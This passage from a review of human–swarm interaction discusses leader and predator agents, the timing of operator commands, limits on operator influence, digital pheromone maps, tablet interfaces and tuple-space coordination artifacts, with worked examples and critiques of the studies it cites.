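They also gave informed members of the same group different preferences. When five members of a group of 100 preferred one direction and five another, the group took the average if the two directions were close together and picked one at random if they were far apart. When the directions were far apart, a majority of six to five was enough to decide which one the group took. The averaging could cause trouble when two operators steer the same flock. If one wants to pass a tree slightly to the left and the other slightly to the right, the flock may head for the tree.

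This model suggests that people could steer a large swarm through a few robots, but it simplifies the task. Its uninformed animals only try to stay with the group, whereas robots may also have to turn to carry out a search or avoid obstacles.

### Leaders and predators

In *Enabling Human Interaction with Bio-Inspired Robot Teams*, Goodrich, Sujit and colleagues (2011) put a person in charge of the special members. *Leaders* attract other agents, *predators* repel them, and both obey only the operator. The followers run the flocking model, but when a leader or predator is in range, they head towards the leader or away from the predator and ignore their neighbours except to avoid collisions. Unlike the animals in the 2005 model, these followers can recognise which agents are steering them.

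In two-minute simulations, an operator guided a school of fish to food, either as a leader or as a predator. Goodrich and colleagues recorded every second which fish were within range of the leader or predator and which were within range of one another. Fish were under the leader's influence about 75% of the time but under the predator's less than a third of the time, because fish that approach a leader stay in its range, while fish that flee a predator leave it. The school also ate more with a leader, and the operator found leading much easier.

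When a person steered, the fish stayed about equally close together under both methods, so the predator did not lose influence because the school fell apart. A program-controlled predator moving in zigzags, however, broke up the school more than a zigzagging leader did. Goodrich and colleagues suggest using predators when an operator wants to divide a group between two tasks or open a gap around a danger.

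They also compared the predator with plain parameter setting, in which the fish spread out evenly and eat whatever they come across. Spreading out was faster with all four arrangements of food, though it became much slower when the food was concentrated in a few large containers. The time with a predator stayed fairly constant because the operator could hold the school at one container until it was empty.

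In a different simulation, with 100 robots in one square kilometre, Goodrich and colleagues tested leaders over a bad radio link. The operator either controlled up to ten real leader robots or dragged a virtual leader across the map, much like a moving beacon. With the virtual leader, every robot near it needed a steady stream of messages. The share of messages that got through was reduced from 100% to 50%, 10% and 1%. The real leaders did better at every level, and the gap in the share of tasks completed widened as the link got worse. A real leader needs to receive an order only once and then draws in its neighbours. However, the simulation assumed perfect communication between neighbouring robots, which is the best case for real leaders.

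These results come from one or two operators, and Goodrich and colleagues call the fish simulations a case study rather than a user study. The difference in how long leaders and predators keep their influence follows from the geometry and probably holds for other operators, but the comparison of ease of use is one person's impression.

The way followers choose their neighbours also matters. In the original model, an animal responds to everyone within a fixed distance. Goodrich and colleagues tried a variant in which it responds to a fixed number of nearest neighbours, however far away they are. With no one steering, 79% of these groups were still connected after 30 seconds, compared with 35% of the groups that used distance. The measure somewhat favoured the variant, especially for the slowest agents, but the figures were still 75% and 26% when those agents were excluded. The operator also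 found the nearest-neighbour school slightly easier to steer. However, the nearest-neighbour groups were less varied, forming neither toruses nor disordered clusters.

### Stakeholders and mediators

Goodrich and colleagues found that leaders that ignored their followers tended to travel to their goal and leave a torus of followers circling behind them. They therefore added *stakeholders*, which respond to their neighbours as other agents do but are also drawn towards a goal. A stakeholder adds the direction of the goal, with a weight of 0.8, to the direction it gets from the flocking rules. This is essentially the rule for informed animals with ω = 0.8. In a torus, a stakeholder circles with the others but spends most of its time on the side nearest the goal.

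One or two leaders or stakeholders had very little effect on groups of about 50 agents. Three of either kind began to shift the group, with about equal effect. With five or more, stakeholders brought the centre of the group closer to the goal than the same number of leaders did, and the results varied less from run to run. If anything, the measurement favoured the leaders, because they all went straight to the goal and were included when calculating the centre. Both kinds followed a program in these runs, with no person steering. Goodrich and colleagues expect stakeholders to be bad at following a moving target because the group holds them back.

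Some groups adapted to their leaders without an explicit rule for doing so. When Goodrich and colleagues gave the agents unlimited attraction and no blind spot, a torus that fell too far behind its leaders became a parallel group, caught up and resumed circling. This took many leaders, 30 or 50 for 80 ordinary agents.

Roundtree and colleagues describe a later study that compared leaders and predators with mediators, which let the operator shape a swarm from positions around it. Operators with leaders gathered the whole swarm and guided it in one direction, and their workload increased. With predators, the swarm broke into smaller groups that operators pushed in different directions, and workload decreased. Operators placed mediators at strategic points and their workload stayed fairly stable, and Roundtree and colleagues suggest that mediators may be easier to use. Leaders, which held influence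 best in 2011, therefore also took more work, perhaps because keeping a whole swarm together and taking it somewhere is harder than scattering it. The 2011 operator's view that leading is easier doesn't seem to apply to everyone.

In experiments that Kolling and colleagues survey, operators had better control when robots could recognise the leader and copy its heading than when the leader only shifted the average of its neighbours' speeds and headings. The second method did better when the robots' sensors made large errors. This makes sense because a robot that copies one leader also copies any error in its measurement of that leader, while averaging over several neighbours reduces the effect of such errors.

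### Waiting before the next command

Followers take time to respond, so an operator who steers through leaders can easily give the next command too soon. Walker, Nunnally and colleagues (2012), in *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Swarms in the Presence of Latency*, introduced neglect benevolence, the benefit of waiting, in the target-search experiment mentioned earlier. Participants steered the swarm over a delayed communication link, which made it harder to control, but a display that predicted the swarm's movements helped to remove this effect. Walker and colleagues also found two equally successful strategies for exploiting the swarm's need to settle, so waiting as long as possible is not a general rule.

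An invented example shows how changing an order too soon can split a flock. Half of the drones turn at 15 degrees per second, and the other half, which carry cameras, turn at 5. All are flying north when the operator orders them east, which will take the slower drones 18 seconds. After 4 seconds the operator changes the order to a heading of 210 degrees, roughly south-south-west. The faster drones have reached 60 degrees, so their shortest turn is to the right, but the slower ones have reached only 20 degrees, so theirs is to the left. The two halves turn away from each other, and the flock splits unless the flocking rules pull them back. If the operator had waited 18 seconds, all the drones would have been facing east and would have turned right.

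In *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms*, Nagavalli, Luo and colleagues (2014) formally defined the idea. They proved that the effect exists for a class of linear systems, in which the rate of change is proportional to the distance from the target state or to a combination of such distances, and gave an algorithm for calculating the best time to issue the next command.

Even the simplest such system shows the effect. Suppose a swarm's robots are 2 metres apart and the gap between their actual and ordered spacing shrinks at a rate of 10% per second. The operator orders a spacing of 12 metres and immediately realises it should have been 7. The table shows when the spacing comes within 10 centimetres of 7 metres and stays there.

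| Wait before ordering 7 metres | Total time needed |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 39 seconds |
| 5 seconds | 29 seconds |
| 7 seconds | 7 seconds |
| 20 seconds | 56 seconds |

Robots in this system move faster when they are further from the ordered spacing, so the exaggerated first order brings them to 7 metres sooner than the correct one would. The operator only has to stop them there. Waiting helps here even though nothing needs to settle, so waiting can help for at least two reasons. In both cases, waiting too long wastes time.

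Few operators could do this calculation in their heads, and Nagavalli and colleagues propose software that works out the best moment for them. In *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction* (Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues, 2015), participants who changed a swarm's shape learned to approximate the best timing themselves, and displays showing the robots' state of agreement could improve their performance.

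### Limiting the operator's influence

An operator can harm a swarm through bad timing or bad information. In *Human-Swarm Interaction as Shared Control*, Crandall, Anderson and colleagues (2017) point out that an operator with full authority becomes a single point of failure, which removes the swarm's main strength. But a swarm can also fail without an operator. They simulated 100 robots that choose a new base the way honeybees choose a nest. Scouts report back to a hub, and better sites get longer "dances", which recruit more scouts. In eight of ten environments, between 58% and 99.5% of the robots committed to the best site. In the other two, fewer than 9% did, because an adequate site was close to the hub and the best one was far away near traps and obstacles.

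Two years later, in *Moderating Operator Influence in Human-Swarm Systems*, Ashcraft, Goodrich and Crandall tested how much influence an operator should have over such a colony. The operator placed beacons that drew robots towards a location. With weak beacons, which attracted only robots that were already exploring nearby, at most 21% of the swarm died when a simulated operator tried to lure it to a site behind traps. With strong beacons, which also called robots out of the hub, at least 80% died. Strong beacons also let a stubborn operator make the swarm choose any site, however bad.

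Ashcraft and colleagues then wrote a program to limit the damage. When a strong beacon attracted robots, the program let only one to five leave in that direction until others returned from there. Simulated operators did better with this limiter. With it, an operator that updated its estimates from the swarm's reports led the swarm to the best site in 63% of runs, compared with 42% with a single beacon and no limiter and 46% with eight beacons.

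Human operators did not benefit. Thirty-six people each steered 100 simulated robots in three missions. Their map was correct in one mission, omitted some sites (including the best one) in another, and showed wrong site qualities in the third. A third of the participants could use up to eight strong beacons at a time, a third could use only one, and a third could use one with the limiter. The table shows how often the swarm chose the best site.

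| | Correct map | Best site missing | Wrong qualities | All missions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight beacons | 6 of 12 | 8 of 12 | 11 of 12 | 25 of 36 |
| One beacon | 11 of 12 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 22 of 36 |
| One beacon with limiter | 9 of 12 | 4 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 18 of 36 |

The swarm found the best site 60% of the time with an operator and 34% of the time without one, so people clearly helped overall. The limiter did worst in total, although differences of this size between the three rows could be due to chance. The effect of influence depended on the quality of the map, and this result, which Roundtree and colleagues summarise, was statistically significant. With a correct map, extra beacons seem to have got in the way, since the swarm never settled on any site in four of the twelve missions with eight beacons. With a bad map, operators used the extra beacons to explore and check what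 the map showed.

The limiter seems to have failed because the simulated operators were a poor model of people. Its restrictions protected the swarm from stubborn orders, but they also stopped participants from breaking a tie when the robots were split between two similar sites. Ashcraft and colleagues conclude that the right amount of influence depends on both the operator's skill and the information. The evidence for the role of information is much better, since the experiment varied the map but did not measure skill. Even this result is hard to turn into a fixed setting, because a designer rarely knows in advance which maps will be wrong.

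### Blending human and swarm control

In *The design of self-organizing human–swarm intelligence* (2021), Hasbach and Bennewitz treat the human, the swarm and the interface as one "joint human–swarm loop" and argue that this loop should balance centralised and decentralised control. They propose a "swarm-amplified human", which integrates the swarm into the low-level functions of the person's nervous system. This is roughly like reaching for a cup, where a person intends the movement but doesn't command each muscle. The design requires modelling both the nervous system and the swarm as self-organising systems. Hasbach and Bennewitz also use a computational experiment to show how a swarm can itself serve as the interface with very little computation.

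The argument gives a reason to stop thinking of the operator as someone outside the swarm who sends it commands. It is less helpful for deciding where the balance should lie, and the results of Ashcraft and colleagues suggest that no single balance suits every mission.

Barclay and Jerath (2024), in *Human-Guided Swarms*, turned the balance into a number that the operator can adjust. Their 16 simulated drones follow the 2002 flocking model, and a person in virtual reality pushes them with two hand-held controllers. Each drone's new direction is

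*d*′ = *d* + α*u*

where *d* comes from the flocking rules, *u* is the person's push and α (alpha) is its weight. The formula closely resembles the one for informed animals, except that every drone gets the push. Each controller defines an invisible plane, and the software calculates the push as if a spring and a shock absorber connected that plane to the drone. Stiffer settings give the person more control, and softer ones leave more to the flock. The operator doesn't have to choose leaders or keep them close to the group, but every drone has to receive the signal, which real leaders make unnecessary.

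In the main test, the drones had to fly through a narrow gap in a wall. The autonomous flock, with α = 0, failed, and a supervisor with α = 5 got the drones through. The comparison is not quite fair, because the autonomous flock was flying in parallel while the guided one was circling when the supervisor took over. It is also hard to tell from the flight data how far the drones were still organising themselves. Barclay and Jerath point out that the drones' roll and pitch hardly changed under human influence, but those are the tilts of individual drones, and a flock could lose its structure without any change in them. They say the next step is to run trials with several participants.

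## Marking a map for drones and robots

An operator who steers through leaders has to keep them close to the swarm. A shared digital map removes that need because the operator can mark a place on it for any vehicle that arrives there later to read. The best-known marks are digital pheromones, which are numbers that vehicles and people add to places on the map and that spread and fade over time. Several systems also let the operator command the vehicles directly, but few of the experiments separate the effects of the marks from those of the commands.

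### How digital pheromones work

Parunak, Brueckner and Sauter (2002), in *Digital Pheromone Mechanisms for Coordination of Unmanned Vehicles*, described a software environment that coordinates computer agents the way many social insects do, and applied it to air combat missions. Insects that use pheromones need neither direct communication nor complex reasoning, partly because some of the information processing happens on the ground. Deposits from several ants add up, the scent drifts to nearby ground, and evaporation removes old information without any ant having to judge its age.

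In the digital version, a program divides the map into places, such as hexagonal cells, and stores a number in each. If there are several kinds of pheromone, for example one for targets and one for threats, each place has one number per kind. The program updates the numbers at every time step. In a form that the group's later papers use, the rule for one kind of pheromone is

*s*ₜ(*p*) = *E* × [(1 − *G*) × (*s*ₜ₋₁(*p*) + *d*ₜ(*p*)) + *q*ₜ(*p*)]

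Here *s*ₜ(*p*) is the strength at place *p* after step *t*, and *d*ₜ(*p*) is the amount that vehicles or people deposit there during the step. *G* is the share that a place gives away to its neighbours, *q*ₜ(*p*) is what it gets from them, and *E* is the share of the total that survives evaporation. Each place divides what it gives away equally among its neighbours, so

*q*ₜ(*p*) = Σ *G* × (*s*ₜ₋₁(*p*′) + *d*ₜ(*p*′)) / *n*(*p*′)

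where the sum runs over the neighbours *p*′ of *p*, and *n*(*p*′) is the number of neighbours that *p*′ has.

When marks don't spread, *G* is 0 and a single mark shrinks. If someone deposits a mark of strength 10 and *E* is 0.9, the mark's strength is 9 after one step, 8.1 after two and 10 × 0.9ᵗ after *t* steps. It is down to 3.5 after 10 steps and falls below 1 after 22.

Now suppose that pheromone spreads, with *G* set to 0.3, and that each cell has six neighbours. After one step the marked cell holds 0.9 × 0.7 × 10 = 6.3, and each neighbour holds 0.9 × 0.3 × 10 / 6 = 0.45. The total is 9, as before, so spreading moves pheromone without creating or destroying any. After two steps the marked cell holds about 4.1, and the cells around it hold about 4.0 between them. A vehicle that would have missed the original cell now has a weak slope to follow.

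Repeated deposits in one place level off. If a sensor adds 1 at every step and there is no spreading, the strength approaches *E*/(1 − *E*), which is 9 when *E* is 0.9, because at that level the place loses as much as it gains. Two sensors that report the same thing raise the limit to 18, so a mark's strength can reflect how many sources support it and how recently they reported.

### From numbers to a move

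A vehicle reads the values in the cells around it, combines the different kinds of pheromone into one score per cell, and picks a cell. It can pick the cell with the highest score every time, or it can choose at random with better odds for higher scores.

Suppose a cell's score is (1 + target) / (1 + threat), a rule invented for this example. A drone has six neighbouring cells. Four are empty and score 1. The fifth has a target mark of 4, so it scores 5. The sixth has the same target mark and a threat mark of 4, so it scores 5/5 = 1. The scores add up to 10. A drone that chooses in proportion to them has a 50% chance of entering the fifth cell and a 10% chance of entering each of the others. If drones always took the best cell, every drone in this position would enter the fifth, whereas random choice keeps some of them exploring.

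The threat mark cancelled the target mark in the sixth cell, although nobody had told the drone how to handle the two together. A pheromone mark changes only *o*, what the drone observes, and the drone's program weighs the mark against its other observations. This is the main difference from the beacon experiment by Kolling and colleagues, where a robot in range switched to the beacon's behaviour regardless of anything else. The designer sets how heavily the drone weighs threats against targets in advance, as part of θ.

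Researchers have since used the method outside combat missions. In *Swarming Unmanned Air and Ground Systems for Surveillance and Base Protection*, Sauter, Matthews and colleagues used digital pheromones to coordinate different types of air and ground vehicles that watched a wide area or protected a base. They built an operator interface to evaluate ways for one person to manage several vehicles and unattended sensors, and demonstrated the technology on real platforms. Air and ground vehicles can follow the same map even if they move very differently, because the marks describe places rather than how to reach them.

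### What fading does to mistakes and old information

The following table shows how long a mark of strength 10 lasts at three fading rates, without spreading.

| Share kept per step (*E*) | Steps until half is left | Steps until less than 1 is left | Deposit per step that holds the mark at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 4 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 6.6 | 22 | 1.1 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 230 | 0.1 |

Suppose each step takes 30 seconds and an operator marks the wrong cell as a target. With *E* at 0.9, the mark takes 11 minutes to fall below 1, and with *E* at 0.99 it takes almost two hours. An operator who notices the mistake can delete the mark, so fading matters most for mistakes that nobody notices. Deleting the mark may not be enough if the pheromone spreads. In the spreading example, clearing the marked cell after two steps would leave about half of the pheromone in the surrounding cells.

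The drawback of fast fading is that correct marks fade as quickly as wrong ones. To keep a minefield marked at strength 10 from fading to 5, the operator has to renew the mark every six steps, or three minutes. With 20 minefields, the operator has to renew a mark every nine seconds, which takes most of the effort that marking a map was supposed to save.

The fading rate should therefore depend on how long the information stays true. If a vehicle reported in a cell has a 10% chance of leaving it in each step, the chance that it is still there after *t* steps is 0.9ᵗ. With *E* at 0.9, the mark fades at the same rate, so its strength is always ten times the chance that it is still correct. A minefield almost never moves, so its marks should hardly fade at all. These differences are a good reason to use several kinds of pheromone with different fading rates, or to let vehicles renew a mark whenever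 they sense the thing it stands for. With renewal, marks for real dangers last and marks for imaginary ones fade, provided that vehicles come close enough to check, which will not happen if a threat mark keeps them all away.

Marks in shared media don't always fade. *Ledger-State Stigmergy* contrasts fading traces with those on a blockchain, where an out-of-date trace remains until someone changes it, unless the program behind it has an explicit expiry rule. A digital map can be designed to do either, and the tablet interface discussed below used marks that stayed until the operator removed them.

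### Marking and commanding in one system

A mark is slow to affect distant vehicles. With the spreading rate used above, a mark of strength 10 placed five cells away arrives after five steps with a strength of about two millionths. This makes marks a poor way to direct a chase. Larger deposits and faster spreading help, but an intruder that moves one cell per step will still be gone by the time the vehicles respond to its old position. Marks are better suited to patrolling, because a place that needs a visit now will probably still need one in a few minutes.

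Gilles Coppin and François Legras tested both situations in 2012 with operators who could mark a map with pheromones and also command the drones directly. They started from levels of automation, a scale that runs from full human control to full machine independence. One commonly used version has ten levels. According to Nam, Li and colleagues (2018), Coppin and Legras modified the scale for swarms so that the user could choose a mode for each control task rather than a single setting for the whole swarm. An operator might, for example, leave the patrol routes to the drones but choose which drone follows an intruder.

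In experiments with patrolling and pursuit scenarios, operators viewed the system positively because they could change the level of automation. This finding only covers their opinions, and people can like having a choice without using it well. It also doesn't separate the value of pheromones from the value of being able to take over when the pheromones are too slow.

Another experiment that Nam and colleagues describe provides somewhat better evidence on performance. The operator could switch the swarm between a high-autonomy mode, in which robots spread into open space by themselves, and a low-autonomy mode, in which the operator chose areas for them. Performance was best when operators used both modes. However, the high-autonomy mode involved no marks, so the result supports combining self-organisation with commands in general but provides little evidence about marking.

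### Moving the object or moving the robots

Patel and colleagues gave their operators the same kind of choice at a much smaller scale, with real robots that push objects across a floor. Participants needed far fewer interactions when they could drag a virtual copy of the object as well as move robots by hand. Patel and colleagues describe the combination of the two modes as remarkably effective, but the details of their study suggest a narrower conclusion.

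When a user drags the virtual object, software directs the robots to drive to positions around the real one, close in until they touch it, turn to face the goal, and push. If a robot falls out of formation, the team returns to its positions and approaches again. Before the user study, Patel and colleagues ran this program ten times with four robots and one object. The object ended up within a few centimetres and about one degree of its target position, and the runs took just over two minutes on average. The robots could therefore already do the task well if someone told them where the object should go.

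Direct commands interrupted that program. When a user moved one robot, the rest of its team froze until that robot reached its new position. This prevented the team from pushing the object while a member was missing, but every correction delayed the whole team.

The number of interactions in the mixed condition ranged from 1 to 8. The median was also 1, so at least half of the participants finished the task with a single gesture, presumably by dragging the object, and did not combine the two modes. The experiment had no condition in which people could move only the object, so it is unclear whether the robot controls helped the other participants or just led them to interfere. Patel and colleagues don't report whether they varied the order of the two tasks. If everyone controlled the robots first, practice may have helped in the second task, but it is unlikely to explain such a large drop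 in interactions.

The case for direct commands rests on a different test. Five robots had to move two objects, but only one robot was assigned to the second object, which was too few to move it. In ten runs, a person waited until the first object had arrived and then reassigned robots to the second. The first object took a median of 159 seconds and the second 363. The person stepped in after a median of 172 seconds, typically about 12 seconds after the robots became free. In most cases the second object would not have moved without this help.

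But the robots needed a person mainly because nobody had programmed them to move on to the next object. Patel and colleagues deliberately kept the transport program simple because they were studying the interface. A rule that sends idle robots to the nearest unfinished object would have made this command unnecessary and saved the 12 seconds. The test is more convincing as an example of how a person who can address individual robots can deal with problems that their program's designer didn't foresee, such as a robot with a broken wheel that still counts as a member of its team.

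*Improving Human Performance in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Interaction* (Patel, 2020) places this study in a series of eight with 122 participants in total. Only this study and the follow-up with pairs of operators, which together had 38 participants, were mainly about the level at which people control the robots. The other six were about what operators should see of one another's and the robots' actions, how operators should communicate, and what happens when information gets lost. These questions become more important when several people can change the same object. If two operators drag it to different goals, the robots can't obey both, even though neither operator has given any robot a wrong order.

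### A tablet with marks and swipes

In the two 2025 papers on a tablet interface, operators marked dangers that the robots couldn't sense, which comes closer to the idea of a shared map. Wattearachchi and colleagues report how well operators did the task, and *A Study on Human-Swarm Interaction* reports how well operators understood the situation. The papers use the same interface and appear to describe the same 31 participants, so they should count as one experiment.

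The participants, mostly students between 25 and 34, helped 20 simulated robots find a single target in an area of 120 by 120 metres. The target gave off a virtual signal that weakened with the square of the distance. The robots used particle swarm optimisation, a search method in which each robot moves partly towards the best position it has found and partly towards the best position that nearby robots have reported. They could find the target without help, but they couldn't detect the hazards, and a robot that entered a hazardous cell stopped working for the rest of the task.

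The operator received messages with the coordinates of hazardous cells and could tap these cells on the map to make the robots treat them as obstacles. The operator could remove a mark with a long press and a confirmation. Swiping across the screen pushed all robots within a certain radius in the direction of the swipe for a few seconds. This was useful mainly for freeing robots trapped between obstacles.

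Both papers call marking indirect and swiping direct, which fits the terms used here, since a mark changes *o* and a swipe changes the action, *a*. A swipe is still less direct than an order to a selected robot, because it moves whichever robots are near the finger. Wattearachchi and colleagues left out the selection of individual robots because it is difficult to tap one robot in a crowd. The marks also differ from pheromones. A robot goes around a marked cell even when there is a strong signal behind it, whereas the drone in the earlier example weighed threats against targets.

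Each person did six five-minute tasks, two for each of three kinds of hazard, making 186 tasks across all participants. "Distributed" hazards appeared in random cells from time to time, like falling rocks. "Moving" hazards shifted to neighbouring cells and left the old ones safe, like an enemy patrol. "Spreading" hazards grew outwards from one cell, like a fire.

At the end of 98% of the tasks, at least one working robot was within 12 metres of the target. At least half of the working robots were that close in 85% of the tasks, and three quarters in 63%. The abstract gives 67% for half of the robots, but in the results this figure refers to the swarm's average position. Participants lost no more than half of the robots in 94% of the tasks, but lost none in only 7%.

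The kind of hazard made a large difference. The table shows medians, with distance measured from the target to the average position of the working robots.

| | Distributed | Moving | Spreading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots lost, of 20 | 3.5 | 7 | 4.5 |
| Distance, both attempts | 5.8 m | 6.0 m | 16.7 m |
| Distance, first attempt | 7.8 m | 2.4 m | 18.3 m |
| Distance, second attempt | 2.5 m | 9.5 m | 11.9 m |

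Wattearachchi and colleagues describe performance with moving hazards as particularly good, but that is true only of the distance, which didn't count robots that had stopped working. Moving hazards destroyed twice as many robots as distributed hazards did. The result would satisfy someone who needs one robot at the target, but not someone who has to pay for the robots.

Marks that never fade may be part of the problem with moving hazards. Each time the hazard moved, the operator had to mark the new cell and, to keep the map correct, delete the old mark and confirm the deletion. An operator who skipped the deletion would gradually close off safe ground. Marks that faded at about the speed of the patrol would have made deletion unnecessary, but they would have been dangerous with a fire that keeps burning where it started. The experiment didn't test this, and robots may also have been lost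 because people marked new cells too late.

### What the operators knew

*Situation awareness* is a person's grasp of what is happening, and researchers usually divide it into perceiving what is there, understanding what it means and predicting what comes next. *A Study on Human-Swarm Interaction* measured it in two ways. For an objective score, the screen went blank twice during each task and participants answered 28 questions in all, for example about where the robots were or how many they might lose in the next few seconds. For a subjective score, they rated their own awareness afterwards. The formula for the second score is

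*U* − (*D* − *S*)

where *U* is how well they felt they understood the situation, *D* is how much attention it demanded and *S* is how much attention they had to give. Someone who reports 14 for understanding, 11 for demand and 18 for supply scores 14 − (11 − 18) = 21.

People with higher objective scores brought the swarm closer to the target. The correlation between score and distance was −0.61 in the second attempt. It was about as strong for perceiving and predicting but weaker for understanding, at −0.32. The paper concludes that interfaces should support awareness because it improves performance. This is plausible, but better performance could also raise the scores, because it is easier to say where the robots are, and where they will be in a few seconds, when nearly all of them are gathered around the target. A better test would be to improve the display for half of the participants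 and compare their robots' performance with that of the other half.

People's ratings of their own awareness had no significant correlation with their performance. The correlation between these subjective scores and the objective scores was −0.51. The paper interprets this as agreement between the two measures, but higher numbers mean more awareness on both, so a negative correlation means that people who knew more tended to feel less aware. Either the sign or the interpretation is wrong. In both cases, the lack of correlation with performance is a reason for caution about studies that rely on operators' opinions of a system, such as the one by Coppin and Legras.

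The evidence on learning is also mixed. Between the first attempt and the second, participants got significantly better with distributed hazards and significantly worse with moving ones. They also improved with spreading hazards, but that could be due to chance. The paper's abstract nevertheless reports improved performance and describes the interface as learnable. With moving hazards, participants also rated the second attempt as more demanding, mainly because the situation seemed less stable. The study does not explain why practice would have made that task harder.

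### Telling the two ways apart

The tablet experiment gave everyone both controls and did not test a swarm without a human operator. The robots could find the target by themselves, so the controls may have contributed little to the 98% success rate. The number of robots lost better measures the operators' contribution, because only the operators knew about the hazards, but there is no figure for how many robots an unattended swarm would have lost.

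An experiment would separate the effects of marks and swipes by comparing four conditions: no human control, marks only, swipes only, and both. If the average losses were 9, 5, 7 and 4 robots respectively, marks alone would save four robots and swipes alone two. Together they would save six if neither affected the other, but in this invented example they save only five, so their benefits partly overlap. Saving seven would be evidence that combining them adds a further benefit. Patel and colleagues could have used the same design with objects and robots, although the condition without human control would have been pointless because their robots don't move until someone sets a goal.

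Even this design would not show whether the tablet needs a human operator. The hazard messages included the exact coordinates, so a short program could have copied them onto the map faster than any person. The benefit of a mark in this experiment comes from passing on the message, and the human adds little except delay. People would have a stronger reason to mark the map themselves if the reports were vague or contradictory, for example if a firefighter said that the smoke "near the warehouse" looked bad and the operator had to decide which cells to close.

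## Building the shared workspace of software agents

Software agents can work in an environment that their designers have invented entirely, whereas a digital map for drones has to match real ground. The designers decide what agents can read and write there, and what happens to the records they leave behind. In the 2000s, some multi-agent systems researchers began to treat the environment as something to design in its own right, as important as the agents. A person who can change the environment's rules can influence every agent that uses it without giving any of them an order.

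### Shared stores and the rules inside them

The best-known environment of this kind is the tuple space. A tuple is an ordered record, such as (dirty, room 4, 7). Agents have three basic operations: "out" writes a record, "rd" reads one, and "in" reads one and removes it. They ask for records by content, for example any record that starts with "dirty", so a record's writer and reader don't need to know about each other. If two cleaning robots try to remove the same record, only one gets it.

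A tuple space always responds to these operations in the same way. *Coordination Artifacts* (Ricci and Viroli, 2005) describes a programmable version, the tuple centre, which can also react to what agents write. A tuple centre is a *coordination artifact*, a lasting object that provides a coordination service to agents. Such an artifact has a usage interface (the operations agents can perform on it), operating instructions (how to use them) and a coordinating behaviour (the rules by which it responds).

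In one of their examples, different agents carry out tasks A, B and C, and C can start only when A and B have finished. The interface has two operations, taking a task and delivering a result, and the instructions are to perform them in that order. The coordinating behaviour consists of two rules. Under the first, if A's result arrives when B's is already there, the tuple centre removes both and writes a record for task C that contains them. The second does the same when B's result arrives last. The agents don't have to know the overall plan, because the tuple centre applies these rules.

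Suppose a manager wants to approve the results before C starts. Under explicit control, the manager would tell the third agent to wait, but the tuple centre lets the manager change the rules instead. The manager makes the existing rules also require a record marked "approved", and adds a third rule for when the approval arrives last. The third agent then finds no task until the approval exists, and its program stays the same. But the manager has to change the rules before the record for task C appears, because the agent may take that record immediately.

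Ricci and Viroli want people to be able to make such changes while the agents keep running, which they call online engineering. An engineer, or an agent with that responsibility, can read an artifact's rules and contents, replace the rules, freeze the artifact, run it one step at a time and restart it. The artifact can also log the agents' interactions, since these all pass through it. TuCSoN, the open-source system behind the example, has operations for reading and replacing the rules of a tuple centre. Ricci and Viroli report no experiment on how well people do this. A wrong rule would affect every agent that uses the artifact and would stay in force until someone replaced it.

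Agents also need to know how to use an artifact. *Operating instructions for intelligent agent coordination* (Viroli, Ricci and Omicini, 2006) describes two ways they can get instructions. In a closed system, the designers build the instructions into the agents. In an open system, which agents from other developers can join, an agent asks for access to an artifact and then reads its instructions.

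The instructions contain a protocol and some advice. In one protocol, an agent asks a question and gets either a failure, after which it can ask again, or an answer, which it has to acknowledge. The infrastructure can enforce this by refusing any action that is out of order. The advice links the actions to what the agent knows. For example, an agent should only ask a question if it doesn't already have the answer. Viroli and colleagues treat the advice as a suggestion, which makes sense because the infrastructure can observe an agent's actions but not its beliefs. They also proved that an agent following properly written instructions always has a permitted next step until it has finished, although this doesn't guarantee that anyone will answer its question.

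### Ordinary actions as messages

Ants respond to a trace in a fixed way, but some agents can work out what a trace means. Omicini, Ricci and colleagues generalise stigmergy to *behavioural implicit communication* for such agents in *A Conceptual Framework for Self-Organising MAS*. An agent communicates this way when it performs an ordinary practical action and also intends others to observe it and understand something from it. For example, one agent is picking up litter on one side of a road, and another sees this and starts on the other side. If the first agent knows the second is watching, its work also serves as the message "I am cleaning here", and the two can divide the road without negotiating.

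For agents to communicate through their actions, the environment must make the actions or their traces visible, the observer must be able to interpret them, and the acting agent must be able to understand how others react. Omicini and colleagues treat stigmergy as the special case in which the observer sees only the traces. They give the example of a sergeant who crosses a minefield and tells the soldiers to walk in his footprints. Each print is a by-product of walking but also an instruction. Fleeing prey, however, does not communicate its position to the predator, even though the predator responds to its movements. Heylighen's definition of stigmergy is broader and doesn't require an intention to communicate.

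The designer of the environment can decide which actions are visible. Omicini and colleagues write Pow(*x*, *y*, α) if agent *x* can observe agent *y* performing action α, and Obs(*x*, *y*, α) if *x* is observing it. When *y* performs α, the environment adds that fact to the stored beliefs of every agent observing the action. The simplest form of coordination needs only one agent to watch another. In the fullest form, mutual coordination, each agent watches the other, knows that the other is watching, and knows that the other intends to coordinate.

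A person could therefore steer agents by changing Pow. Suppose ten software agents review applications. If each can see which applications the others have opened, they can avoid duplicating work without anyone assigning them. The person may also want to hide the agents' verdicts from one another, so that the second review of an application is independent of the first. Omicini and colleagues offer this as a framework and did not test it with running agents, so it is unknown how reliably agents would draw the right conclusion from what they see.

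### Sorting records with local rules

The rule "C waits for A and B" states the desired result directly. Rules are much harder to write when the result has to come from many small actions. *Designing self-organising environments with agents and artefacts* (Gardelli, Viroli and colleagues, 2008) uses an example of this, *collective sorting*, as a test case. Agents write records of several kinds into several tuple spaces, and the designers want each kind to gather in its own space, so that an agent that has found one invoice will probably find others there. Nobody decides in advance which space gets which kind, and the sorting has to continue while agents add, move and remove records.

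A helper agent at each space sorts the records. The other agents never interact with the helpers and only find that similar records tend to be together. The designers have full control over the helpers because they write the helpers' program, but they influence the other agents only through what those agents observe.

The idea comes from ants, which gather scattered brood into piles. *Designing Self-Organising MAS Environments* (Gardelli, Viroli and colleagues, 2007) starts from a model in which an ant that perceives *f* items nearby picks one up with probability (*k*₁/(*k*₁ + *f*))² and drops one it is carrying with probability (*f*/(*k*₂ + *f*))². If both constants are 2, an ant near 8 items has a 4% chance of picking one up and a 64% chance of dropping one. The helpers adapt this model by taking samples, because counting all the records in every space would take too much work.

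In the 2008 version, each helper repeats four steps.

1. It picks another space at random.
2. It reads a random record from its own space.
3. It reads a random record from the other space.
4. If the two records are of different kinds, it sends a record of the second kind from its own space to the other, provided it has one.

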